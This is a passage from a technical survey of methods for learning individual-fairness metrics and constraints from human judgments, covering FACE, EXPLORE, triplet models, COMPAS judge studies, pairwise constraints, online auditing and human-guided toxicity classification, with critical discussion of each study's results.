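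Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, one that reflects experience and one that reflects gendered wording. In a group of comparable CVs, the first barely changes and the second varies widely. FACE drops the second, so the distance between any two CVs becomes the difference in experience. The researcher must decide in advance how many directions to remove. FACE estimates which directions to ignore, but it gives all the remaining ones equal weight.

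The second method, EXPLORE (Embedded Xenial Pairs Logistic Regression), needs pairs that a judge has labelled comparable or not comparable. It assumes that

P(comparable) = 2 / (1 + e^d),

where d is the squared distance between the two embeddings. Two identical cases are certain to count as comparable. At d = 1 the chance is about 54 per cent, and at d = 3 it is about 9 per cent. EXPLORE searches for the matrix that makes the observed labels most probable, so it does estimate how much each remaining difference matters. A distance of 1 then has a meaning in terms of the judge's answers, but someone still has to decide how large a gap in scores it should permit.

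Mukherjee and colleagues recommend FACE when the groups are clean, meaning their members differ only in sensitive ways, and EXPLORE when people are less sure which cases are comparable. If the members of a group also differ in relevant ways, FACE removes some of those differences too, and more data of the same kind won't correct this. Their error bound shows how clean the groups must be. When the weakest sensitive direction varies eleven times as much as the strongest other direction, mixing the two adds at most 0.1 to the error in the matrix, where the largest possible error is 1. When it varies only twice as much, the bound is 1, so it doesn't limit the error.

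Both methods can use human feedback, but the experiments used substitutes for it. In the first experiment, Mukherjee and colleagues tried to remove biased associations from word embeddings. They gave FACE 1,200 popular baby names from New York City as one comparable group, since a program that screens CVs, for instance, should treat all names alike. They gave EXPLORE 50,000 pairs of names as comparable and 50,000 pairs of a positive and a negative word as not comparable. They then ran ten standard association tests, three for harmless associations, such as flowers with pleasant words, and seven for unwanted ones, such as European-American names with pleasant words.

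Both methods kept the three harmless associations. EXPLORE removed five of the seven unwanted ones, as did FACE when it removed 50 directions. An association counted as removed if it was no longer statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, and some were only just above that threshold, with p-values of 0.06 to 0.08. Neither method removed the association of mathematics with male terms and the arts with female ones. The baby names contained no words like "he" and "she", and Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that adding such terms might help.

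The second test used income records for 48,842 people. Two people counted as comparable if they were of opposite gender and in the same income bracket (above or below $50,000), and as not comparable if they were in different brackets. The researchers fitted EXPLORE to these labels, removed a gender direction from the result, and passed it to SenSR, an existing method for training a model to be fair under a given metric.

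| Model | Balanced accuracy | Consistency when marital status changes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 82.9% | 0.848 |
| SenSR with its earlier metric | 78.9% | 0.934 |
| SenSR with EXPLORE, using gender | 79.4% | 0.966 |
| SenSR with EXPLORE, without gender | 78.9% | 0.933 |

Most of the improvement in consistency over ordinary training came from SenSR, and the extra gain from the learned metric disappeared when the classifier left gender out. The labels also define similarity by the quantity that the model predicts, an approach that Gillen and colleagues objected to. If a woman earned less than $50,000 because her employer underpaid her, the labels would make her comparable to lower-paid men and not to the better-paid men who do the same job.

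### Triplet answers with mistakes

Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, return to triplet queries and allow the judge to make mistakes on any of them. They also fit a Mahalanobis distance, and apply the Bradley–Terry model to squared distances:

P(i is closer to j than to k) = 1 / (1 + e^(d²(i, j) − d²(i, k))).

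The method first roughly estimates every distance from how often each person comes out as the more distant one. It turns these estimates into a starting matrix, then adjusts the matrix in small steps that make the observed answers more probable. Olson and colleagues prove that the result approaches the true matrix as the number of people grows, provided only a few combinations of features matter.

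Ilvento needs some numerical answers to set the scale of her distances. Olson and colleagues get the scale from how often the judge gives the less likely answer, which their model links to the difference between two squared distances. The fitted distances between the same people will therefore be larger if the judge answers more consistently. Individual fairness permits larger score gaps at larger distances, so if a lender used the fitted distances without rescaling them, replacing a judge with a more consistent one would loosen the fairness requirement.

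The researchers tested the method on simulated answers. For each of two artificial and three real datasets, they drew a random matrix to define the true metric and generated answers to half of all possible triplets. The method recovered the matrix well. They then trained classifiers to be fair under the recovered metric and measured how much the errors grew when a person's record changed by an amount that is small under that metric. Using the true metric instead changed the result by less than 1 per cent. The method therefore works when answers follow the assumed model, but these tests do not show whether real judges answer this way.

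### A study with former jurors

Wang and colleagues collected judgments from people in the United States who said they had served on a jury. They recruited 29 through the online platform Prolific and excluded anyone who failed an attention check or finished in under 45 minutes, which left 20. The survey took about 71 minutes on average and paid £8.50 plus a bonus.

Each judge saw the same 200 defendants from the COMPAS data in random order, with their demographic details and criminal history. For each one, she rated from 1 to 5 how likely the person was to commit another crime within two years, decided whether to grant bail, and rated her confidence in that decision. The bail decisions matched the defendants' later behaviour 62.4 per cent of the time, about the same as in earlier studies with this task.

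Wang and colleagues then tried three ways of fitting a Mahalanobis distance to the risk ratings:

- Large Margin Nearest Neighbor (LMNN) pulls defendants with the same rating together and pushes others out of their neighbourhood.
- Mahalanobis Metric for Clustering (MMC) spreads apart pairs with different ratings while keeping pairs with the same rating close.
- Least Squared-residual Metric Learning (LSML) uses the triplets derived from the ratings, so it can take account of how far apart two ratings are.

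The first two treat ratings as unordered labels, so a 1 differs from a 2 as much as from a 5. The researchers compared all three with two baselines that use no judgments: the Euclidean distance between records and a distance that corrects for correlations between features. They fitted each distance on 140 defendants, tested it on the other 60, and averaged the results over ten random splits.

On triplets, the learned distances ordered defendants by similarity clearly better than both baselines did. To the researchers' surprise, the three methods performed about equally well at predicting a defendant's rating from the ratings of the five nearest neighbours, with the learned distances only slightly ahead.

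The paper's numerical table comes from a different test, which uses the COMPAS tool's own scores from 1 to 10 instead of the judges' ratings. The table gives the share of triplets that each distance gets wrong. Each triplet compares two people with a first person. The left-hand column below shows the gap required between those two people's scores, so the triplets generally get easier further down. The learned distance is the better of two versions of LSML.

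| Setting for the score difference | Euclidean distance | Learned distance | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 ± 0.037 | 0.38 ± 0.035 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.40 ± 0.027 | 0.37 ± 0.037 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.35 ± 0.031 | 0.30 ± 0.034 | 0.05 |
| 6 | 0.31 ± 0.033 | 0.29 ± 0.060 | 0.02 |

Only the gain of 0.05 is larger than the spreads of both distances, although Wang and colleagues describe the margin as large. If the spreads are standard deviations over repeated splits, the averages are more precise than the spreads suggest, and that gain is probably real. The gains of 0.02 are hard to distinguish from chance. A distance that gets 29 to 38 per cent of triplets wrong is still a poor guide to any single comparison, since random guessing would get half of them wrong.

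The judges' ratings may not measure fairness, which is a bigger problem than the size of the gains. Wang and colleagues assume that the ratings reflect each judge's sense of fairness, but the survey asked about risk. The bonus paid 10 cents for each bail decision that matched the defendant's later record and took away 10 cents for each that didn't. If youth predicted reoffending, a judge would have earned more by holding it against a defendant, even if the judge thought that was unfair.

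The bail decisions show that a risk rating doesn't determine how a judge would treat someone. Among defendants they rated extremely likely to reoffend, judges granted bail to 18.9 per cent on average, but one judge released none and another released 76.5 per cent. For those rated merely likely to reoffend, the range was 0 to 95.6 per cent. The judges nearly agreed only on defendants they considered extremely unlikely to reoffend, releasing 96.8 to 100 per cent of them. Two judges could therefore give identical ratings, and so produce the same learned distance, but make very different bail decisions.

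Deriving triplets from ratings also loses information, because the ratings place defendants on a single line from low to high risk. If a judge gives a 4 to both a teenager with one violent charge and a fifty-year-old with a dozen thefts, the two count as close in the derived triplets. If the researchers had asked her to compare defendants directly, she might have said that each was more like someone with a different rating. The study therefore doesn't test whether people can answer triplet queries about fairness, or whether their answers would fit a Mahalanobis distance.

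The features may also be unsuitable. *Effort-aware Fairness* (2025) asks whether people compare others by a feature's total value or by how it has changed over time. A judge who cares about change might see two defendants with five prior offences each as very different if one has stopped offending and the other hasn't, but no matrix can recover that difference from the number of offences alone.

Later work comes closer to asking about fairness directly. Shah (2026), in *Elicited Adaptation*, uses COMPAS cases to study both similarity judgments and the score gaps that people accept. *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation* (2025) proposes a test for completed metrics. Judges would see two defendants whom the metric rates as very similar but whose risk scores are very different, and say whether the difference is fair. If they often say yes, the metric is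 rating people as similar whom the judges consider different. Researchers could, for example, test metrics with and without race to decide whether to include it.

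## Using pairwise constraints without fitting a distance

A Mahalanobis distance can represent a judge's views only if those views match its formula. Jung and colleagues avoid this problem by not fitting a distance. They use each answer as a pairwise constraint, a requirement on how a model treats two specific people, and search for the most accurate model that meets the constraints.

### Turning answers into constraints

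The program stores each of the four possible answers as a set of ordered pairs. The pair (Blake, Williams) means that Williams must be treated at least as well as Blake, and (Williams, Blake) means the reverse. The program stores both pairs if a judge wants the same treatment for both people, and neither if the judge sees no constraint.

One person does at least as well as another if their chance of the good outcome is at least as high. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that this may be looser than the judge intended. Two defendants who each have a 50 per cent chance of release meet a same-treatment constraint exactly, even if one goes home and the other stays in jail.

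The answers don't have to be consistent with any metric, or even obey the triangle inequality. If a judge finds x similar to both r and y, but finds r and y dissimilar, Jung and colleagues record two same-treatment constraints and leave r and y unconstrained. A model that meets both constraints exactly still gives r and y the same score, because both must match x. This is allowed, since an unconstrained pair may be treated equally, but it shows that a judge cannot require different treatment.

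For the same reason, giving everyone the same score satisfies any set of answers, so the program always has a solution. If the answers together require A to do at least as well as B, B as well as C, and C as well as A, the model can give all three the same score. Contradictory answers can still reduce accuracy.

### An allowance for each pair and a budget for all of them

Few useful models meet every constraint exactly, so Jung and colleagues add two settings. The tolerance, γ, is the gap in chances they allow for any one pair. The budget, η, limits how far the model may exceed that tolerance on average.

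Suppose a judge says that Williams should do at least as well as Blake, but the umpire lets Blake off 80 per cent of the time and Williams 50 per cent, a gap of 0.3. With γ = 0.1, the first 0.1 is allowed and the remaining 0.2 is an excess violation, which counts against the budget.

In full, the program looks for the model with the lowest error rate that satisfies

pᵢ − pⱼ ≤ γ + αᵢⱼ for every ordered pair (i, j), and

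(1/|A|) Σ wᵢⱼ αᵢⱼ ≤ η.

Here pᵢ is person i's chance of the good outcome and αᵢⱼ is the excess for the pair, which can't be negative. The weight wᵢⱼ is the share of judges who want j to do at least as well as i, and |A| is the number of ordered pairs that the researcher asked about. If nobody constrained a pair, its weight is zero, so any gap between the two people adds no penalty.

Jung and colleagues illustrate the budget by adding John McEnroe, whom the umpire lets off 90 per cent of the time. Half of the judges want Williams to do at least as well as Blake, and 70 per cent want her to do at least as well as McEnroe. Three people form six ordered pairs, so with γ = 0 the average is (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4) / 6, or about 0.072, and the umpire just fails a budget of 0.07. With γ = 0.1, both gaps shrink by 0.1, the average falls to about 0.052, and the umpire passes.

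Because the budget limits an average, it doesn't protect any particular pair. With 1,000 pairs, γ = 0 and η = 0.01, the weighted excesses may add up to 10. The model could spread this total in small amounts across many pairs, or completely violate ten unanimous judgments. Setting η to 0 holds every constrained pair to the tolerance.

### The learner and the auditor

Jung and colleagues solve the problem as a game between a learner, which proposes classifiers, and an auditor, which charges for violations. Both are parts of the program, so the auditor isn't one of the judges. The game goes as follows:

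1. The auditor sets a price on a violation of each ordered pair. All the prices start out equal.
2. The learner finds the classifier with the lowest total of errors and charges. A price on (Blake, Williams) makes a good outcome for Blake more expensive and one for Williams cheaper by the same amount.
3. The auditor raises the price for pairs whose gap exceeds what the settings allow. A separate price on the whole budget goes up when the learner overspends it.
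4. After many rounds, the program keeps all the learner's classifiers and picks one at random for each decision.

The last step turns yes-or-no classifiers into probabilities. If the classifiers from 1,000 rounds give Blake a favourable outcome 800 times and Williams 500 times, Blake's probability of that outcome is 80 per cent and Williams's is 50 per cent.

The learner's task in each round is an ordinary classification problem in which some mistakes are weighted more heavily than others, so existing software can handle it. If the software solved it perfectly, the final model's error would be as close to the lowest possible as the researcher likes, with violations only slightly above the limits. Solving it perfectly can be very hard in the worst case, so in practice the learner uses a heuristic and the guarantee doesn't strictly apply.

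### A study with 43 students

Jung and colleagues tested the method on people by recruiting 43 undergraduates at a research university as judges. Each judge read a description of the COMPAS data, then saw 50 random pairs of defendants and said whether the model should treat the two in each pair equally. One sample pair was a 25-year-old white man with six prior offences and a 29-year-old African-American man with ten, both charged with felonies. The researchers gave no guidance about fairness, so a judge could ignore race, for example, or discount the records of minority defendants because of overpolicing.

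The judges asked for equal treatment 1,432 times, in about two-thirds of the pairs they saw. The researchers then fitted a separate model to each judge's constraints. They set η to 0 and varied γ from 0, where constrained pairs must have identical chances, to 1, where the constraints have no effect. The heuristic worked well enough that the game typically settled within 1,000 rounds.

Without constraints, the model was wrong about 32 per cent of the time. For some judges, it could become much fairer by their standards with only a slight rise in error. For the judges who were hardest to satisfy, the error rose towards 50 per cent as γ fell, and the model could do no better than mix its most accurate predictions with random ones.

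Judges who set more constraints were generally harder to satisfy. At γ = 0.3, the correlation between the number of constraints and the error was about 0.69, so the number accounts for roughly half of the variation in error between judges. Among judges with about 16 constraints each, the error still varied by nearly 8 percentage points. Jung and colleagues expected the constraints that raised the error to be those linking someone who was rearrested to someone who wasn't, since equal predictions must be wrong about one of them. But the number of these constraints was less strongly correlated with the error (0.489).

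The rise in error depends as much on the model as on the judges. One judge's 50 pairs involve at most 100 of the 5,829 defendants. A model that could make exceptions for those people would lose less than two percentage points of accuracy, even if it got every one of them wrong. The study used linear threshold rules, which add up weighted features and compare the total with a cut-off. Such a rule can't change its prediction for one defendant without changing it for many others. The heuristic may also have missed better models. Predicting that nobody will be rearrested satisfies every constraint and is wrong only 46 per cent of the time, so an error of 50 per cent is higher than the constraints require.

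Jung and colleagues also combined all 1,432 constraints, set γ to 0 and varied the budget for average violation. The model returned to its lowest error once that budget reached about 25 per cent. They take this to mean that roughly a quarter of the constraints cause all the conflict with accuracy.

The most accurate model already satisfies three-quarters of the constraints, so enforcing those wouldn't change any decision. The remaining quarter, which lower accuracy when enforced, are the ones where the judges disagree with the model. A budget large enough to restore full accuracy therefore discards the judgments that would have changed the model's decisions.

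Enforcing the judges' constraints more strictly also tended to narrow the gap in false positive rates between white and African-American defendants. The link was much weaker for other pairs of racial groups.

Jung and colleagues call their findings preliminary. The judges were students rather than people affected by COMPAS scores, and the researchers warn against using the results to change COMPAS. They suggest that a proper application might ask prison inmates. They also measured error and fairness on the same records they used to fit the models, so the results don't show how the models would treat new defendants. Judges could only say whether two people should be treated equally, so the study didn't test answers that favour one person, which are the framework's main addition to Dwork's definition. Jung and colleagues also don't report whether any judge would endorse the model built from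 her answers.

### A graph of equally deserving people

Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum (2019), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations*, also collect judgments about pairs, but use them to change the data rather than to constrain the model. They draw a fairness graph, in which a line joins two people who deserve the same treatment. Judges can supply the lines by comparing pairs or by sorting people into classes of equal merit.

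Some people are hard to compare directly. Successful researchers in programming languages typically have fewer citations than successful researchers in machine learning, so a recruiter who compares one of each may misjudge them. Lahoti and colleagues suggest ranking each field separately and then linking people at the same level, such as the top 10 per cent of each. This spares the judge the difficult comparison, but the researcher, rather than the judge, then assumes that the top 10 per cent of one group deserve the same treatment as the top 10 per cent of the other.

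The method then gives each person a new, shorter list of numbers. It chooses the lists to minimise

(1 − β) × (squared distances between people with similar records) + β × (squared distances between people joined in the graph),

where β sets how much the judgments count. A further condition stops the method from giving everyone the same list. Any ordinary classifier can then use the new lists in place of the original records.

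In the version that Lahoti and colleagues test, the method multiplies each person's record by one fixed matrix, V, to produce the new list. The same matrix works for people whom no judge has seen, so the method covers them without further questions. The squared distance between the new lists for records x and y is (x − y)ᵀVVᵀ(x − y), which is a squared Mahalanobis distance with M = VVᵀ. The method therefore covers new people by fitting a distance, although Lahoti and colleagues don't ask anyone to specify one.

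It also doesn't guarantee that any particular pair will be classified the same way. Two people joined in the graph usually end up close together, but a classifier's decision boundary can still fall between them.

Lahoti and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 simulated university applicants, one group of whom had test scores inflated by retakes and coaching. A simulated judge compared 5,538 pairs and joined applicants who ranked at the same level within their own groups. The classifier that used the new lists treated joined applicants more alike than its competitors did, and it also predicted more accurately who would complete graduate school. The gain in accuracy makes sense because the simulated judge's answers already corrected for the inflated scores. The experiment shows what the method can do with good judgments, but it does not show that people would provide them. Lahoti and colleagues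 also applied the method to human judgments about COMPAS defendants and about crime in neighbourhoods, and conclude that it is practical.

### A judge who only points out violations

Both methods collect judgments before the model makes any decisions. In online learning, the model decides about a small group of people in each round, then adjusts based on the results and a judge's objections.

Gillen and colleagues require the judge to name every pair that the model treated too differently. Each objection rules out some of the Mahalanobis distances that the judge might have in mind, so they still learn a distance indirectly. This strong assumption about the judge lets them prove that the number of rounds with a violation above any fixed size has a limit that doesn't depend on how long the system runs. If the threshold for a violation shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of rounds, the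 limit grows only with the logarithm of that number.

The fairness requirement applies only within a round. Someone refused a loan in March has no complaint under it if a similar person gets one in April. Gillen and colleagues limit it this way so that the model can improve without being bound by choices it made before it had any information about the judge's standard. They also note that if the requirement applied across rounds, no method could guarantee both few violations and accuracy close to that of the best fair model.

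In *Metric-Free Individual Fairness in Online Learning*, Bechavod, Jung and Wu drop the Mahalanobis distance and ask the judge to name only one violating pair per round, if there is one. The judge's standard can change from round to round. Their method turns each objection into made-up training examples. Suppose a lender's model gives two applicants repayment scores of 0.8 and 0.4, and the judge objects. The method adds many copies of the first applicant labelled as having defaulted, and equally many copies of the second labelled as having repaid. Ordinary training on these examples pulls the two scores together. With ten applicants per round and a violation margin of 0.1, the method needs at least 110 copies of each.

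The number of copies sets a fixed trade-off between fairness and accuracy, so a model that is unusually accurate in rounds without objections can offset violations in other rounds. The paper's original proof missed this, and the 2022 revision corrects it. The limit on violations now depends on an extra assumption, that the model does no better in the objection-free rounds than the best model that is fair in every round. Bechavod, Jung and Wu argue that something close to this will usually hold, for example when each round's applicants resemble those in other rounds.

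*Monotone Individual Fairness* (Bechavod, 2024) lets the exchange rate change as objections come in, so that violations count for more when the judge is strict. In the published version, the limits on violations and on lost accuracy both grow with T^(3/4), where T is the number of rounds. *Individually Fair Learning with One-Sided Feedback* (Bechavod and Roth, 2022) had studied a harder case, in which a lender finds out whether someone would repay only if it accepts them. It also allowed a panel of judges instead of one. With one-sided feedback, Bechavod (2024) proves limits that grow with T^(5/6).

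Ignoring constant factors, which can be large, the bounds would allow violations in about 32,000 of a million rounds in the easier case and 100,000 in the harder one. The share of rounds with violations shrinks slowly towards zero, but applicants in those rounds still get unfair decisions.

These guarantees also depend on a judge who never misses a violation above the stated size. Ten applicants form 45 pairs, and even a judge who may name only one violation must check all 45 before reporting none. Over thousands of rounds, people would surely miss some.

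### Coverage and legibility

Dropping the metric removes assumptions that the judges' answers may not fit. The researcher also no longer has to convert a ranking of distances into a scale, but someone still has to choose γ, and that choice matters just as much. At γ = 0.3, two people who "must be treated the same" can have chances of 40 and 70 per cent.

The drawback is that a list of constraints covers only the people on it, so any effect on new people comes through the model. A linear rule that changes to satisfy fifty pairs changes for everyone, while a flexible model might satisfy those pairs as exceptions and treat all other similar people as before. Jung and colleagues prove that violations on new pairs will be about as common and as large as on the judged ones, given enough data and a simple enough class of models. But this guarantee is about averages, so a particular applicant can't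 use it to determine whether the model has treated her fairly compared with a particular similar applicant.

A fitted distance does give an answer for that pair. The answer may be wrong, but the applicant can compute the distance, compare it with the gap in scores, and dispute the weights in the matrix. A single constraint is easier to understand than the matrix, since anyone can read two records and see what the judge decided. But 1,432 constraints don't form a rule that a person could read and dispute.

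Online learning leaves even less to inspect. When a judge objects to scores of 0.8 and 0.4, the program isn't told whether she would also have objected to 0.7 and 0.5. Bechavod points out that even after the last round, the program may not have identified which models would have satisfied the judge throughout. An outside inspector would have the current model and a record of past objections, but no separate standard to check the model against. The inspector could estimate how often the model fails by asking judges about a fresh sample of pairs and counting the violations, but this couldn't prove that the model treats every similar pair alike.

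## Learning which sentences should be treated alike

Jung and colleagues' constraints cover only pairs that a judge has seen. In *Human-Guided Fair Classification for Natural Language Processing*, Dorner, Peychev and colleagues (2022) try to extend such constraints to new pairs by training a second model to predict how judges would answer. Their task is toxicity classification, in which a program decides whether an online comment is abusive enough for a moderator to remove. Each pair is a real comment and a version that mentions a different group of people.

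### Why a list of words is not enough

Earlier researchers usually made such pairs from a fixed list of words. A program replaces "Christian" with "Muslim", for example, and the classifier must give both comments the same label. This method misses any reference to a group that isn't on the list. It also ignores context, so it can turn "white house" into "black house", or describe Barack Obama as white.

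Some swaps also produce pairs that shouldn't be classified the same way. Dorner and colleagues give the example "I don't like this movie. It is so old". Replacing "old" with "gay" turns a harmless complaint into a slur. A classifier that must treat the two alike has to either remove the complaint or leave the slur up.

### Producing candidate pairs

Dorner and colleagues started from a public dataset of about two million online comments and rewrote some of them in three ways:

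- **Word replacement**, with a much longer list than earlier work had used.
- **Style transfer.** One model recognises which groups a comment mentions. The program hides words until that model no longer detects the group, and a second model fills the gaps with text about another group.
- **GPT-3**, a language model from 2020, which they asked to rewrite a comment about a different group or to repair the errors left by a word swap.

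They discarded rewrites if the first model detected no change in the group. The final pool of 100,000 pairs included 42,500 from word replacement, 42,500 from style transfer, and 15,000 from GPT-3.

GPT-3's rewrites varied in quality. In one comment, it changed "Latina beauty queen" to "Muslim beauty queen" and left most of the text unchanged. But it reduced a sarcastic request for evidence about Republicans to "Christian people are against gays."

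### What the judges were asked

The judges were US workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Pilot runs had attracted bots and people who misunderstood the task, so each worker first had to answer nine out of ten easy questions correctly. The main question was whether it would be unfair for a moderator to delete one of two comments but not the other. Workers could also say that deleting the first would require deleting the second, or the reverse, or that any combination was acceptable.

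Dorner and colleagues then reduced each answer to one of two labels: the pair deserves equal treatment, or it is an exception. They prove that, for a classifier that always gives a definite verdict, these labels can express any requirement a distance could impose. Two verdicts either match or differ, so the gap D between them is 0 or 1. The condition D ≤ d therefore restricts only pairs whose distance d is below 1, and those pairs must get the same verdict. The judge can identify these pairs without putting her answers on a numerical scale.

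But a yes-or-no label records only that a pair is an exception, so it can't express a one-way judgment. Someone who would delete the "gay" comment and keep the "old" one may still think that deleting the "old" one would require deleting the "gay" one.

In the first study, nine workers judged each of 720 pairs, 240 from each way of rewriting.

| Source of the pair | Answers calling unequal treatment unfair | Pairs where most workers gave that answer |
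|---|---|---|
| Word replacement | 85.9% | 97.5% |
| Style transfer | 85.2% | 96.2% |
| GPT-3 | 83.2% | 93.7% |

The simple word swaps did at least as well as the others here, although they came from an older list of only 50 terms. These 720 pairs covered only changes between male and female, Christian and Muslim, and black and white. The full pool covered many more groups, and some of its rewrites turned a comment about gender into one about religion. Dorner and colleagues drew 500 pairs at random from this pool and showed each to five workers. Most of the five wanted equal treatment for only 78.8 per cent of the pairs. The wider range of swaps probably explains much of the difference.

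For these 500 pairs, and for the answers used to train the similarity classifier, workers predicted what the average American would say. The first study asked for both this prediction and the workers' own opinions, and the totals were similar. Dorner and colleagues still warn against using the labels to evaluate fairness in high-stakes applications, because the workers were neither experts in hate speech nor the people affected by moderation.

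### Predicting the answers

Asking people about all 100,000 pairs would have been too expensive, so Dorner and colleagues used active learning, in which a program selects the examples for people to label. In each of six rounds, it selected 1,000 pairs whose labels it predicted with the least certainty, and one worker judged each pair. This gave 5,490 usable labels. The similarity classifier, a small language model, takes both comments as input and estimates the probability that the pair is an exception.

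Of the 500 test pairs, 394 deserved equal treatment and 106 were exceptions. The next table converts the average results into numbers of pairs. At a lower threshold, the classifier needs less evidence to label a pair an exception.

| Rule | Exceptions found, of 106 | Other pairs wrongly flagged, of 394 | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat every pair alike | 0 | 0 | 78.8% | 50.0% |
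| Classifier, threshold 0.5 | 30 | 18 | 81.1% | 62.0% |
| Classifier, threshold 0.1 | 37 | 28 | 80.7% | 64.0% |
| Classifier, threshold 0.01 | 49 | 52 | 78.3% | 66.7% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on the two kinds of pair, so a classifier that flags no exceptions scores 50 per cent. Even the most sensitive version missed more than half of the exceptions, and about half of the pairs it flagged deserved equal treatment. On the 720 pairs from the first study, where exceptions were rare, the classifier was right at most 93.8 per cent of the time, compared with 96.1 per cent for simply judging that every pair deserved equal treatment.

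The classifier picked up some real patterns. It often flagged pairs in which a group name had replaced "boy" or "man". One comment teased "you boys" about fishing on vacation, and the rewritten version changed "boys" to "Hindus". Judges often saw such pairs as exceptions because the new version can sound mocking.

Part of the difficulty was that some of the labels were wrong. Dorner and colleagues noticed that the classifier labelled too many pairs equal, so they picked 500 pairs that both the worker and the classifier had labelled equal, choosing those on which the classifier was least confident. They asked two more workers about each pair. In 47 per cent of cases both new workers disagreed with the first, so the majority label changed to exception. These were the most doubtful labels, so the share of wrong labels overall must be lower. The corrections nearly doubled the share of exceptions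 that the classifier found at the 0.5 threshold, from 15.1 to 28.6 per cent.

Random mistakes may not be the whole explanation. When the researchers replaced the judges with simple artificial rules and reversed 30 per cent of the answers, the same method reached a balanced accuracy of about 79 per cent. The method had 10,000 answers to learn from in that test, so the comparison isn't exact, but the result suggests that people's judgments were harder to learn than the rules.

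### Training the toxicity classifier

The last step was to train a toxicity classifier on the pairs. For each pair of comments s and s′, the training procedure adds a penalty,

λ · |l(s) − l(s′)|,

where l is the classifier's raw score before it becomes a probability, and λ sets how much equal treatment counts against accuracy. If the two raw scores are 2.0 and 0.5 and λ is 5, the penalty is 7.5. The penalty pulls the scores together but doesn't guarantee the same verdict for any particular pair.

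Dorner and colleagues measured equal treatment by taking the test pairs that most judges wanted treated equally and calculating the share that got the same verdict.

| Pairs used in training | Balanced accuracy | Equal treatment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2% | 82.1% |
| Word replacement, 50 terms | 87.1% | 92.8% |
| Word replacement, longer list | 87.2% | 95.8% |
| Full pool | 85.9% | 96.5% |
| Full pool, filtered by the similarity classifier | 85.9% | 97.4% |

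Nearly all of the improvement came from the candidate pairs. The longer word list alone accounts for 13.7 of the 15.3 percentage points and required no human judgments. Filtering the full pool added 0.9 points, which is within the margin of error, and accuracy didn't improve. The human answers showed that most of the candidates were sound, but the specification learned from them contributed little to the final model.

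Filtering did help when the pool contained many bad pairs. The researchers added 10,000 pairs, each matching a toxic comment with an unrelated harmless one. Balanced accuracy fell to 71.1 per cent on average, with large differences between training runs, and filtering raised it to 79.3 per cent. They also tried perfect filters based on their artificial rules. One rule treated every pair from style transfer and GPT-3 as an exception, and filtering by it raised balanced accuracy from 85.6 to 87.5 per cent with no loss of equal treatment. The other rule gave no clear benefit. A learned specification is therefore more useful when many of the candidate pairs are bad, and most of the candidates in this study were good.

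Training the classifier to treat pairs equally also changed the gaps between groups. After training on the full pool, the average gap in how often it correctly left harmless comments up shrank from 20.9 to 6.1 percentage points. The average gap in how often it caught toxic comments grew from 5.8 to 15.7 points. The measure of equal treatment can't detect this kind of harm, because two toxic comments that both stay up get the same verdict. *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection* (2025) similarly reports that training on swapped sentences made the treatment of non-toxic text more equal and that of toxic text less equal.

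### Passing one test and failing another

A figure such as 97 per cent also depends on where the test pairs come from. Dorner and colleagues trained classifiers on pairs from one source and tested them on pairs from the others. The figures below are the shares of pairs that got the same verdict, whether or not a judge had approved the pair.

| Trained on | Tested on 50-term swaps | Tested on longer-list swaps | Tested on style transfer |
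|---|---|---|---|
| No pairs | 78.4% | 81.3% | 76.7% |
| 50-term swaps | 98.3% | 89.1% | 86.3% |
| Longer-list swaps | 93.1% | 98.2% | 90.5% |
| Style transfer | 95.3% | 97.1% | 95.4% |

A company that trained and tested its classifier on the 50-term list would report 98 per cent equal treatment, but the same classifier labels the two sentences differently in nearly 14 per cent of style-transfer pairs. Each classifier has partly learned to ignore the particular changes it saw in training, rather than that the group shouldn't matter.

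Training on style-transfer pairs generalized best to the other sources, probably because the rewrites are more varied, but it lowered balanced accuracy by about one percentage point more than training on either word list did. Someone who writes a specification as a set of pairs therefore has to choose the source of the pairs as carefully as they choose the judges.

### Newer models as generators and judges

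Nobody seems to have repeated the whole sequence with newer language models between 2024 and 2026. Researchers have replaced parts of it, and usually a model now does the judging as well as the rewriting.

Sturman, Joshi and colleagues (2024), in *Debiasing Text Safety Classifiers through a Fairness-Aware Ensemble*, used a language model that can adjust the rest of a sentence to fit the new group, so that a Muslim friend who went to mosque becomes a Hindu friend who went to temple. A second model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, then flagged rewrites that no longer made sense or deserved a different label. For example, asking for a "cool straight bar" might sound exclusionary in a way that asking for an LGBTQ+ bar does not. After people reviewed the flagged cases, the researchers removed only 43 of about 16,000 examples.

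*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a repeat, though it studies a chatbot's full answers instead of a verdict. The language model Kimi K2.5 wrote 2,582 pairs of requests that differ only in the race or gender they mention. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, labelled the pairs under a written policy that the researchers developed with domain experts. It marked 1,737 pairs as needing equivalent answers, 379 as needing different ones, and 466 as acceptable either way.

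Exceptions made up about 0.3 per cent of one dataset, 21 per cent of Dorner and colleagues' sample, and 33 per cent of the latest one, counting the pairs where either answer was acceptable. These shares differ too much for anyone to assume a fixed rate and skip the checking. The datasets contain different material, so the figures don't show which judge was right.

It is also uncertain whether a model can replace the human judges. In *Fair Like Us?* (2026), which concerns the fair division of resources, language models matched an individual participant's answer 55 to 67 per cent of the time. They did best where people largely agreed, and those cases least need a judge. *When Objectives and Evaluators Disagree* (2026) finds correlations of only 0.21 to 0.35 between two models' ratings of 160 pairs of messages and those of one human annotator. One annotator is a weak standard, but the result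 gives no reason to drop the human check.

Demir and colleagues acknowledge that their labels rest on contestable views about when race or gender should matter. They trained a small language model so that a reward model would score its answers to both versions of a request about equally well. Their best method made the answers more even-handed than ordinary training did. They also trained on pairs that need different answers, applying the method only to pairs labelled equivalent. The answers that should differ maintained their quality. But they compared this with ordinary training, not with applying the method to every pair, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the labels.

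The results again depended on the test. One of their methods did well on multiple-choice and yes-or-no fairness tests but much worse when the model wrote full answers. Their best method did worse than ordinary training on questions that require different treatment, taken from the benchmark *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025).

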